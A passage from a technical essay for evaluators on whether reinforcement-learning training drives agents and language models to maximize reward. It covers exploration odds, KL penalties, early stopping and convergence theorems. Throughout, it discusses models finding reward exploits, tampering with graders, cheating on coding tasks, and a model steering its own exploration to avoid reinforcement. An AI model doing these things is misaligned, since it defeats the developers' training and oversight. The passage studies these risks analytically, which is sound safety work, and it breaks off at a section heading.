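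2. If reward arrives only at the end, count the action sequences and estimate how many of them succeed.
3. Compare both numbers with the steps in the run.
4. If the run is much shorter, name the structure that could have made up the difference, such as informative intermediate rewards, similar states that share a best action, or a base model that already does most of the task. Then look for evidence that the task has it.

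For a language model that writes 1,000-token answers, the first step gives an absurdly large number, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The evidence concerns the fourth step. Many different answers to a math problem are correct, and the base model may already produce one of them in ten attempts. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyzes how much this head start matters in a simplified setting where the algorithm can only draw samples from the model. The key quantity is coverage, which is roughly the probability the base model gives to good answers. Low coverage doesn't have to increase the data an algorithm needs, but it sets a minimum running time for every algorithm in this setting.

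An agent may be near-optimal even if its run was much shorter than a lower bound, because the bound only guarantees that some environment of that size is hard, and the real task may be easy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that earlier theoretical bounds correlate poorly with where deep reinforcement learning succeeds in 155 benchmark environments. An agent may also be far from optimal after a run longer than an upper bound, because the upper bounds hold for algorithms that sample every state-action pair or explore deliberately, and common deep reinforcement learning methods do neither.

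In a large environment, the bounds therefore give an evaluator no reason to presume that an agent is or isn't near-optimal. Someone who argues that an agent must be near-optimal because it trained for a long time needs a further assumption about the task. As with policy-gradient training, that assumption is more plausible for ordinary skills than for tampering with a reward process, at least if the tampering takes many exact steps and earns no reward until the last one. But a model that learned from pretraining how such processes work would not have to search blindly, so the lock is a fair comparison only for an agent without that knowledge.

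## Check whether training ever tries the rewarding behavior

The tabular theorems assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A real training run tries a limited number of behaviors, most of them chosen by the policy being trained. If the behavior that earns the most reward never occurs in an episode, no update can include that reward. An evaluator should therefore estimate how likely the agent was to try a reward exploit during training before accepting that it must have learned the exploit.

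### How agents explore

The simplest method is to add random moves. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but acts at random on a fraction ε of its steps. Suppose the corridor robot's estimates favor the bin from every position, and 10% of its steps are random, half of them to the right. It then moves toward the button with probability 0.05 per step. The chance of 20 such steps in a row is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. Routes with some steps back also count, and the standard formula for random walks includes them:

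chance of reaching the button = (19 − 1) / (19²¹ − 1) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

Here 19 is the ratio of left steps to right steps, 0.95/0.05, and 21 is the distance from the bin to the button. At a billion episodes a second, the robot would need more than a billion years on average to press the button once.

The result depends heavily on what the robot has already learned:

| Robot's behavior | Chance of reaching the button in one episode |
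|---|---|
| Moves at random everywhere | 1 in 21 |
| Prefers the bin at the start (10% random steps), moves at random elsewhere | 1 in 380 |
| Prefers the bin everywhere, 50% random steps | 1 in 5 billion |
| Prefers the bin everywhere, 10% random steps | 1 in 4 × 10²⁵ |

The button is easy to find before the bin's value has spread through the table and practically impossible to find afterwards.

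*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares exploration methods on an N by N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and each action moves it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of -1. Each step toward the chest carries a small penalty, and the agent has to learn which of its two actions moves it right in each cell.

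An agent that acts at random reaches the chest with probability 1/2^N per episode, so it needs 2^N episodes on average. For N = 50, that is about 10¹⁵. Adding random moves to an otherwise greedy policy is no better, because the penalty for each step right biases the agent away from the chest. Rewarding the agent only for what it can learn on its next step also fails, because once it knows what both actions do in the first cell, another step right is penalized and teaches it nothing immediately.

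Directed exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to N. An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise, so it goes right whenever it knows how, and it learns the best policy within 50 episodes. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible version of the environment at random from its current beliefs before each episode and acts as if that version were true. This takes at most about twice as long as the optimistic approach. Osband and colleagues also discuss bonuses for rarely visited states, which work well only if the measure of rarity suits the task.

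Language models explore mostly by sampling from their own policy. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which GRPO draws several answers per prompt from the current model, checks them and updates the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, survey the ways in which developers widen this search:

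- **Temperature.** Dividing the model's scores by a number above 1 flattens its probabilities. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens, so a token that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes about 32 times less likely. Nonsensical tokens gain as well.
- **Entropy bonuses.** An extra term in the objective rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out.
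- **Novelty rewards.** Some methods reward improbable tokens, which a model can collect by writing incoherent text. Others score the novelty of whole answers.
- **Search.** The model branches into several continuations at the tokens where it is least certain.
- **Curricula.** Training starts with easy problems, or starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back. In the corridor, this would mean placing the robot beside the button first.

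Yang and colleagues conclude that most of these methods vary individual tokens or local decisions and seldom vary the overall strategy. A thousand differently worded answers may all follow the same approach, so varied output is weak evidence that training tried an unusual strategy, such as tampering with the grader.

### Estimating whether a run finds a behavior

If each sample shows a behavior with probability p, the chance that n samples include it at least once is

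1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a language model would produce some exploit once in a billion samples, a run of 10 million samples has about a 1% chance of containing it. Reaching a 50% chance requires about 700 million samples, and reaching a 95% chance requires three billion.

Finding the exploit once may not be enough for training to learn it. In the two-action policy from the section on policy gradients, with a learning rate of 1 and no reward for the other action, one success raises the exploit's probability from one in a billion to about seven in a billion. The next success still takes more than 100 million samples on average.

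An evaluator can make the estimate in four steps:

1. Define the behavior broadly enough to include every version that the reward would favor.
2. Estimate its probability per sample in the base model and again at several checkpoints.
3. Combine these probabilities with the number of samples in the run.
4. Look for anything that could raise the probability during training, such as easier tasks that teach parts of the behavior, or text from which the model could have learned about it.

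Defining the rewarding behavior too narrowly underestimates the chance that training tries it. If there are 100 unrelated exploits, each with a one-in-a-billion probability per sample, 10 million samples have a 63% chance of including at least one.

The probability is also hard to measure. If 10 million samples contain no instance of the behavior, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below three in 10 million, which is 300 times the rate in the example. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of a set of test queries is to elicit the behavior, then extrapolates the trend in the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen over many more queries. The method assumes that past queries resemble future ones. It is meant for models in use, so an evaluator of a training run would have to repeat it as the model changes.

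The most serious weakness is that training on one task can change the probability of success on another. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The base model never produced a correct answer, so every reward was zero and the model had nothing to learn from. The standard method failed, and so did three methods designed for sparse rewards.

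The model learned the task when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which it could sometimes solve. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Someone estimating the odds from the base model's success rate would have concluded that the model could not learn to solve the large graphs.

But some easier graphs, with two branches of five nodes or five branches of two, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that did not work on the large graphs. By the same reasoning, a model that learns small exploits in training may become much more likely to try large ones, but only if the small ones teach the skills that the large ones need.

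### Turner's cocaine argument

An agent may also leave a behavior untried because trying it would be foolish. Turner's 2022 essay gives the example of a very rewarding drug across the ocean, cocaine. Turner argues that if a learning algorithm guaranteed a policy that maximizes reward, it could force a person to become an addict.

People escape this because they learn from what they do, and they do not try everything. Turner expects that real general-purpose agents will not try everything either, because an AI that tried every action at least once in the real world would quickly kill itself. Such agents would not try to take control of their reward, so nothing would reinforce doing so. Turner therefore holds that the convergence theorems do not apply "even in spirit."

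Turner accepts that an agent that presses its reward button while exploring would become more likely to press it again. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. The argument therefore depends on what the agent tries early in training.

Paul Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Another commenter pointed out that small mismatches are probably everywhere. A model that learns from human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like, and trying this is neither rare nor dangerous.

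The comparison with cocaine also assumes that experiments are risky or irreversible. In a simulation that resets after every episode, a model risks nothing by tampering with its tests, and training samples the tampering as often as any other equally likely behavior. Turner's argument is strong for drastic real-world actions, such as seizing the computers that assign reward, but weak for low-risk exploits in a sandbox. In principle, a model that understood its training could also steer its own exploration by avoiding behavior it did not want training to reinforce.

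### Agents that must try everything

Turner's remark that an agent which tries everything would soon kill itself has a formal counterpart in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), which studies agents that learn over a single unending lifetime without resets. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the gap between its expected future reward and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.

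They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it has permanently lost any real opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven," meaning no way to get close to the maximum reward forever.

1. Suppose that, in some situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries a certain plan only a finite number of times, say nine.
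2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximum reward forever after the tenth try.
3. An agent that stops at nine would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. An agent with the guarantee must therefore try every plan infinitely often.
4. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and it falls to zero as the tries continue.

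A similar result holds for agents whose gap shrinks only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues also found that the three best-known agents with such guarantees, one of which uses Thompson sampling, try everything even where a heaven exists.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in a trap it can't escape counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would earn more.

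The theorem covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why some such assumption is necessary. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent without further information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

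Their solution is a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do. If what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, the average amount per step by which it falls short of the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks. Cohen and colleagues had proved a related result for an agent called Mentee. In tests on a grid with hidden traps, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee also beat the three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps.

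Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't imply that the agent will find the reward-maximizing policy. If the mentor never tampers with the reward, the agent can match the mentor without tampering.

### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it learns and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward, so it explores only when it expects to gain more reward than it gives up. Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known example, AIXI, in 2000. It is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment.

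Such an agent may never find the optimal policy. Suppose the corridor robot believes there is a 30% chance that stepping right would break it permanently. Going for the button is then worth 0.7 × 1.35 ≈ 0.95 per episode, less than the 1 it gets from the bin. The robot therefore always goes to the bin and never learns whether stepping right is safe. If it is safe, the robot gets 0.35 less than it could in every episode, even though it acted sensibly on its beliefs.

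Leike and Hutter (2015) prove a general version of this result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from doing so. This "dogmatic" prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally until AIXI departs from the policy, and then never gives reward again. While AIXI follows the policy, it never sees evidence against this belief. It learns to predict the rewards of its own behavior correctly, but not the rewards of behavior it avoids.

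Less extreme priors can also end exploration. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a particular prior, the agent should try the second action at the beginning. But if it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 102/103 sure that the switch will never happen. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent keeps choosing the first action. If the second action switches to 1 at step 1,000, the agent gets half of the available reward from then on.

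The Bayes-optimal policy does converge to the optimum if the agent knows that it can get from any state to any other and its horizon grows without limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that in other cases, adding exploration such as Thompson sampling can make the policy converge. But Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent of this kind will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. In a dangerous environment, an agent that explores sensibly may therefore have no guarantee of ever finding the policy with the highest reward.

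### What a model can learn without trying

The strongest reply to all these exploration arguments is that a pretrained model can infer that an exploit would earn reward before trying one, because it can learn from text how graders work. A person can likewise know that cocaine is pleasurable without taking it.

Berglund and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea in *Taken out of context*. They trained LLaMA-7B, a language model, with PPO on a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment plus 10 for answering in German. The prompt asked in English for a movie review and did not mention German. Beforehand, they had fine-tuned some copies of the model on documents that included descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and other copies on the same documents without those descriptions.

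The copies that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus, and their reward leveled off at 0.94. The copies that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, with an average reward of 9.16. The two sets of fine-tuning data differed by less than 10%.

The experiment shows that a few documents can make training quickly find a behavior it would otherwise never find. The descriptions made German answers more likely, and PPO reinforced the ones it sampled, so the result does not show that the model reasoned about reward. The probability of a behavior depends on what the model has read, and an evaluator who treats exploration as a blind search can misestimate it by many orders of magnitude.

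More recent work applies the same approach to realistic exploits. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced a 2025 Anthropic study of models that learn to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehave in unrelated tests. They told the models about the exploits before reinforcement learning began, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. This made the exploits much easier to find, so the results are better evidence of what happens after a model finds an exploit than of how often it would find one unaided.

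Turner's 2022 essay considered the objection that an agent might think early in training, "If putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it," and that training would reinforce this thought. Turner replied by asking why anyone should expect that thought more than one about the color of the walls. In 2025, Turner conceded that this reply had overlooked pretraining, which makes thoughts about reward possible from the start, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. Turner still regards the question as empirical.

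This concession matters because training can strengthen reasoning about reward on ordinary tasks, even if no sample contains tampering. A model that reasons about what the grader wants and then solves a math problem correctly gets the same reward as a model that simply solves it.

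## Write down the objective that training optimizes

The convergence theorems are about expected return, but developers often train on something else. They add a bonus for varied behavior, charge the policy for moving away from the base model, or stop the run early. A run that converges perfectly then reaches the optimum of the modified objective, and that policy may earn much less reward than the best one available. An evaluator can calculate the difference in five steps:

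1. Write down the reward as the training code computes it, after any clipping or rescaling.
2. Add every other term in the objective, with its strength.
3. For each penalty, note whether it measures distance from a fixed base model or from a recent copy of the policy.
4. Note when the developers stopped the run, and why.
5. Use the formulas below to calculate how often the resulting optimum shows the behavior of concern.

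### Entropy bonuses

Developers use entropy bonuses to widen exploration, but the bonuses also change the optimum. The entropy of a policy in one state is −Σ π(a) ln π(a). It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With a bonus of strength α, the objective in that state is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ π(a) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

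Q(a) − α (ln π(a) + 1) + λ = 0

Therefore ln π(a) equals Q(a)/α plus a number that is the same for every action, and the optimum is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / (sum of exp(Q(s,b)/α) over all actions b)

Every action keeps some probability, and the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their values divided by α. If the corridor is a single choice between the bin (worth 1) and the button (worth 1.35), the optimal robot goes to the button 97% of the time at α = 0.1 but only 67% of the time at α = 0.5. A robot that goes to the bin a third of the time may therefore be optimal for the objective it was trained on.

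In tasks with many steps, Q has to include future bonuses as well as future rewards. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) writes the optimum with these "soft" values. At α = 0.5, the soft value of the choice between bin and button is 1.55, which is more than the robot can earn from either because it includes a bonus of 0.32 for giving both options some probability.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that the KL penalty generalizes the entropy bonus. If the base policy gave every action equal probability, the two would be the same apart from a constant.

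### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let q be a policy that gives each possible answer y a probability q(y). The penalized objective is

J(q) = (average reward under q) − β KL(q ‖ base)

where KL(q ‖ base) is the sum of q(y) ln(q(y)/base(y)) over all answers. The optimum is

p(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of base(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof measures the distance from any policy q to p.

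1. By the definition of p, ln p(y) = ln base(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z.
2. Putting this into KL(q ‖ p) gives KL(q ‖ base) − (average reward under q)/β + ln Z.
3. The first two terms together equal −J(q)/β, so KL(q ‖ p) = ln Z − J(q)/β.
4. Rearranging gives J(q) = β [ln Z − KL(q ‖ p)].

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p is the only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with the calculus used above for the entropy bonus. The identity in step 4 also gives the exact amount by which any other policy q falls short of the optimum, β KL(q ‖ p).

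Suppose that a base model takes a rewarded shortcut in 0.1% of its samples. The shortcut earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The penalty then multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^(1/β):

| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Shortcut rate, from 0.1% in the base model | Shortcut rate, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
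| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | more than 99.99% | 99.8% |

A policy that maximizes reward alone would take the shortcut every time. At β = 0.2, that policy scores 1 − 0.2 × ln 1000 = −0.38 on the penalized objective, which is worse than the untrained base model's 0.001. The optimal policy for the penalized objective scores 0.0275 and takes the shortcut 13% of the time. Measured by reward without the penalty, the optimal policy has a suboptimality gap of 0.87, which further training on this objective would not close.

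Only the difference in reward between behaviors matters. If ordinary answers earned 0.9 instead of 0, the shortcut's advantage would be 0.1, and its odds would rise only 2.7-fold at β = 0.1. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β, so β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the reward lost to the penalty at the order of β times the KL divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the base model. The bound follows because the penalized optimum scores at least as well on J as the reward maximizer does. In the example, the bound is 0.1 × ln 1000 = 0.69 at β = 0.1, while the reward actually lost is 0.04.

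The formula also yields a test of whether a run has reached its optimum. Taking logarithms gives

β ln(trained(y)/base(y)) = r(y) − β ln Z

If the run has converged, the left side should differ between two answers to the same prompt by exactly the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.1, the example gives 0.69 for the shortcut and −0.31 for other answers, a difference of 1. To run this test, an evaluator needs both models' probabilities for the same texts.

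*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the result for agents that act over many steps, replacing answers with whole sequences of states. If the environment is random, an agent can only approximate this optimum, because it can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of the environment's responses.

### Penalties that move with the policy

Some methods measure the penalty from a recent policy instead of the base model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures it from the policy that collected the training data, because in large systems that policy is often several updates old. The optimum of each step has the same form, with the data-collecting policy in place of the base model.

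Over many steps, the result depends on which policy the penalty measures distance from. With β = 1 and a penalty that measures distance from the fixed base model, the shortcut rate in the example stays at 0.27% however long training lasts. If the penalty measures distance from the latest policy, each exact step multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e, so the rate is 13% after five steps, 96% after ten and more than 99.99% after twenty. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that, in general, K such steps at strength β give the same policy as a single exact step at strength β/K.

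A moving penalty therefore limits how fast training proceeds but doesn't change what it converges to. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that after t exact steps the gap in plain reward is at most ln(1/p₀)/(ηt), where p₀ is the base model's probability of an optimal answer and η is the step strength, equal to 1/β. For the shortcut with η = 1, this bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 after 691 steps, although 12 steps are enough. The convergence argument is much stronger for a run with a moving penalty than for one with a penalty fixed at the base model.

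### Right-or-wrong rewards

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when answers are rewarded only as right or wrong, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum expected reward. A model that repeats one memorized correct answer is therefore as optimal as a model that gives hundreds of different correct ones, and an evaluator cannot use the convergence theorem to predict which of them training will produce.

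Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives the five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is correct half the time. Filtering the base model, which means discarding its wrong outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, gives 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0.

When several policies score equally well on the objective, the training algorithm determines which one training approaches. Under plain softmax policy gradient with exact gradients, each correct output's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the second output extends its lead over the other two. When the policy answers correctly 99% of the time, the three correct outputs have probabilities of about 4%, 78% and 17%. In the limit, the second output has all the probability.

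A KL penalty selects one policy. It multiplies the probabilities of all correct outputs by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the base model. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the closest fully correct policy to the base model. To see how the penalty ranks policies, Dymetman compares the filtered model with three others: one that always gives the first output, one that is 93% filtered model and 7% wrong outputs, and one that gives the third output 88% of the time and is correct 98% of the time. Their scores on the penalized objective are:

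| Policy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.861 | 0.965 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Always the first output | 0.539 | 0.885 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 93% filtered model, 7% wrong | 0.842 | 0.908 | 0.926 | 0.93 |
| Mostly the third output | 0.735 | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.98 |

The filtered model scores highest of the four when β is below about 0.28. Above that, the varied policy with 7% errors scores higher, because staying close to the base model then counts for more than avoiding errors. If the network cannot represent the filtered model, the ranking of the other three matters. At β = 0.2, the varied policy ranks second. At β = 0.05, the policy that mostly repeats the third output scores higher than the varied policy, and at β = 0.01, so does the policy that always gives the first output, because a weak penalty lets a small gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss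 of variety.

A network can easily learn to repeat one correct answer but may be unable to match the base model's proportions over all correct answers. Dymetman demonstrates the consequence with a tiny model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A text is correct if its last token equals its first, which holds for 9 of the 27 possible texts and for about 35% of the base model's output. The trained network chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot make the third depend on the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one text.

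The same network could stay closer to the filtered model, and Dymetman treats its failure to do so as a defect of the objective. But the network that minimizes KL(filtered ‖ network) is correct only about 39% of the time, while the collapsed one is almost always correct. Which is better depends on whether users want variety. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. That prediction fits reports that after this kind of training, a model's single answers improve, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts.

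Collapse can happen even in a network that can represent the filtered model. In a version where the third token can depend on both earlier ones, gradient ascent still collapses when β is small, but starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β largely prevents this.

Dymetman also suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β, since the one determines the other on any given prompt:

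1/β = ln(target odds of success) − ln(base model's odds of success)

For a 90% success rate, β should be about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A base model that succeeds 90% of the time needs no training. Using the same β for every prompt therefore gives very different success rates on easy and hard prompts.

### Penalized training as Bayesian updating

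The penalized optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. In the shortcut example at β = 0.2, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the evidence favors the shortcut by 148 to 1. The resulting odds are 148 to 999, which is the 13% probability in the table.

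Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains why the method works better than reward maximization. If one text has the highest reward, a model that maximizes reward produces only that text, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They note that methods which match a target distribution without maximizing reward also work well, and they attribute the method's success to the matching.

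On this reading, the trained model is the base model with some of its behaviors made more frequent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to use pretrained models safely as predictors, describes β as setting the strength of the update, which becomes infinitely strong without the penalty. A commenter on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, described the penalty as a way to extract one particular conditioned distribution from a predictor. This reading gives no more reason to expect the trained model to search for the highest possible reward than to expect the base model to do so. But the update also makes reasoning about the grader more frequent if that reasoning raises the score.

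Someone who defends the reward-maximizer view can fold the penalty into the reward, so that the model maximizes

r(y) − β ln(q(y)/base(y))

Korbak and colleagues accept the algebra but call this a mere redescription. The modified reward for an answer falls as the policy gives that answer more often, so it isn't a fixed ranking of outcomes that an agent could pursue. At the optimum, every answer has the same modified reward. In the example at β = 0.2, it is 0.0275 for both the shortcut and the ordinary answers.

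Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading does not explain why, in experiments, average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The formula does imply this relationship when rewards are normally distributed. With standard deviation σ, the optimum raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). The Bayesian reading also leaves out exploration, which is a more basic omission. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, criticizes a popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference because that approach neglects how an agent's actions affect what it will observe and learn.

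### Where the penalty stops holding the model back

The strongest defense of the convergence argument is that a weak penalty hardly changes the optimum. Behavior that occurs once in N base-model samples and earns Δ more reward than everything else becomes more likely than not once β falls below about Δ/ln N. With Δ = 1, this threshold is 0.145 for the shortcut and 0.048 for an exploit that occurs once in a billion samples. The penalized optimum shows the behavior in about half of its samples at the threshold, and in at least 99.9% of them at half the threshold, where it is almost indistinguishable from a pure reward maximizer.

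A weak penalty also makes the optimum harder to reach. As an earlier section explained, low coverage by the base model sets a minimum running time. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives the formula, which Foster and colleagues proved. In hard cases, the number of samples needed is at least on the order of the smaller of e^(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward, and the largest factor by which the optimum raises any answer's probability. For the one-in-a-billion exploit at β = 0.04, the optimum uses the exploit 99% of the time. The first quantity is then 72 billion and the second is about one billion, so a hard case would take at least on the order of a billion samples.

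The penalty can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. Suppose the base model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gets a reward above one million once in 10,000 samples, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average reward by 150 with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.003. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could raise its average reward by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

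If the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy is no more useful than the base model. The Bayesian formula also fails, because Z is infinite and the penalized objective has no optimum. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and the base model's distribution of quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the answers grow without limit.

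Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found distributions consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial text also found no extreme rewards. Using the best such text for 1% of answers would raise average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. Quality still falls with heavy optimization in practice, which they attribute to errors that are not independent of quality. Rewards of 0 or 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, so the problem concerns learned reward models and unbounded rewards such as trading profits.

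Some developers drop the penalty. Dymetman cites recent work arguing that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. An evaluator cannot use the penalized optimum to predict the behavior of a model trained without the penalty, and needs to know how far the training run went.

### Early stopping as a second way to stay near the base model

An unpenalized run that starts from the base model and stops early may end close to the base model. For the exact steps described above, early stopping and a fixed penalty give identical results, with the number of steps corresponding to 1/β. In the shortcut example, stopping after five steps of strength 1 gives the same model as converging under a fixed penalty with β = 0.2.

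Similar results hold for simpler machine learning problems. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) gives a nearly necessary and sufficient condition for an optimizer's path to match a series of penalized solutions. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) links early-stopped mirror descent, the family that includes the exact steps, to penalties on a general kind of distance. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) connects ordinary gradient descent to a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The results for convex losses do not automatically carry over to large networks, whose training objectives are not convex.

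The best evidence for language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained GPT-3-style models with PPO against a learned reward model, while a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the base model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not affect the gold score at a given KL divergence, so they call its effect "akin to early stopping." The penalty did raise the learned reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between learned and gold scores. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

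Under plain softmax policy gradient, early stopping and a penalty lead to different policies. In the five-output example, a run stopped at 99% correct has already moved most of its probability to the second output, whereas a penalized optimum with the same accuracy keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Stopping at 75% correct distorts these proportions much less, giving 16%, 49% and 35% for the three correct outputs, compared with 20%, 44% and 36% in the base model. Further training doesn't change a model that has converged on the penalized objective, but it moves an early-stopped model closer to the reward maximum.

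Developers who stop early need a rule for when. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for reward models trained on human comparisons. If the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base model is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, it pays to move to a KL divergence of about 4.1 with 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000. Beyond that, the reward model has no more information to offer. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the comparisons, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

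*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a pessimistic rule that stops optimizing an imperfect reward before continuing could reduce the true reward. The rule prevented that reduction in every test, but lost between 10% and 44% of the available reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

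## Find the best policy the agent can represent

The tabular theorems compare an agent with π*, the best of all policies. An agent's observations, memory and computing power limit which policies it can follow. Those policies form its policy class, and the best of them is the one with the highest expected return. Abel and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume that the class contains a policy good enough to count as solving the task.

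If it doesn't, the suboptimality gap has two parts. Writing J for expected return,

gap = [J(π*) − J(best in class)] + [J(best in class) − J(agent)]

More training can reduce the gap between the trained policy and the best policy the agent can represent, but not the gap between that best policy and the optimal policy π*. The best representable policy can also behave quite differently from π*, so an evaluator who predicts behavior from π* can be wrong even about a perfectly trained agent.

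### Three positions that look alike

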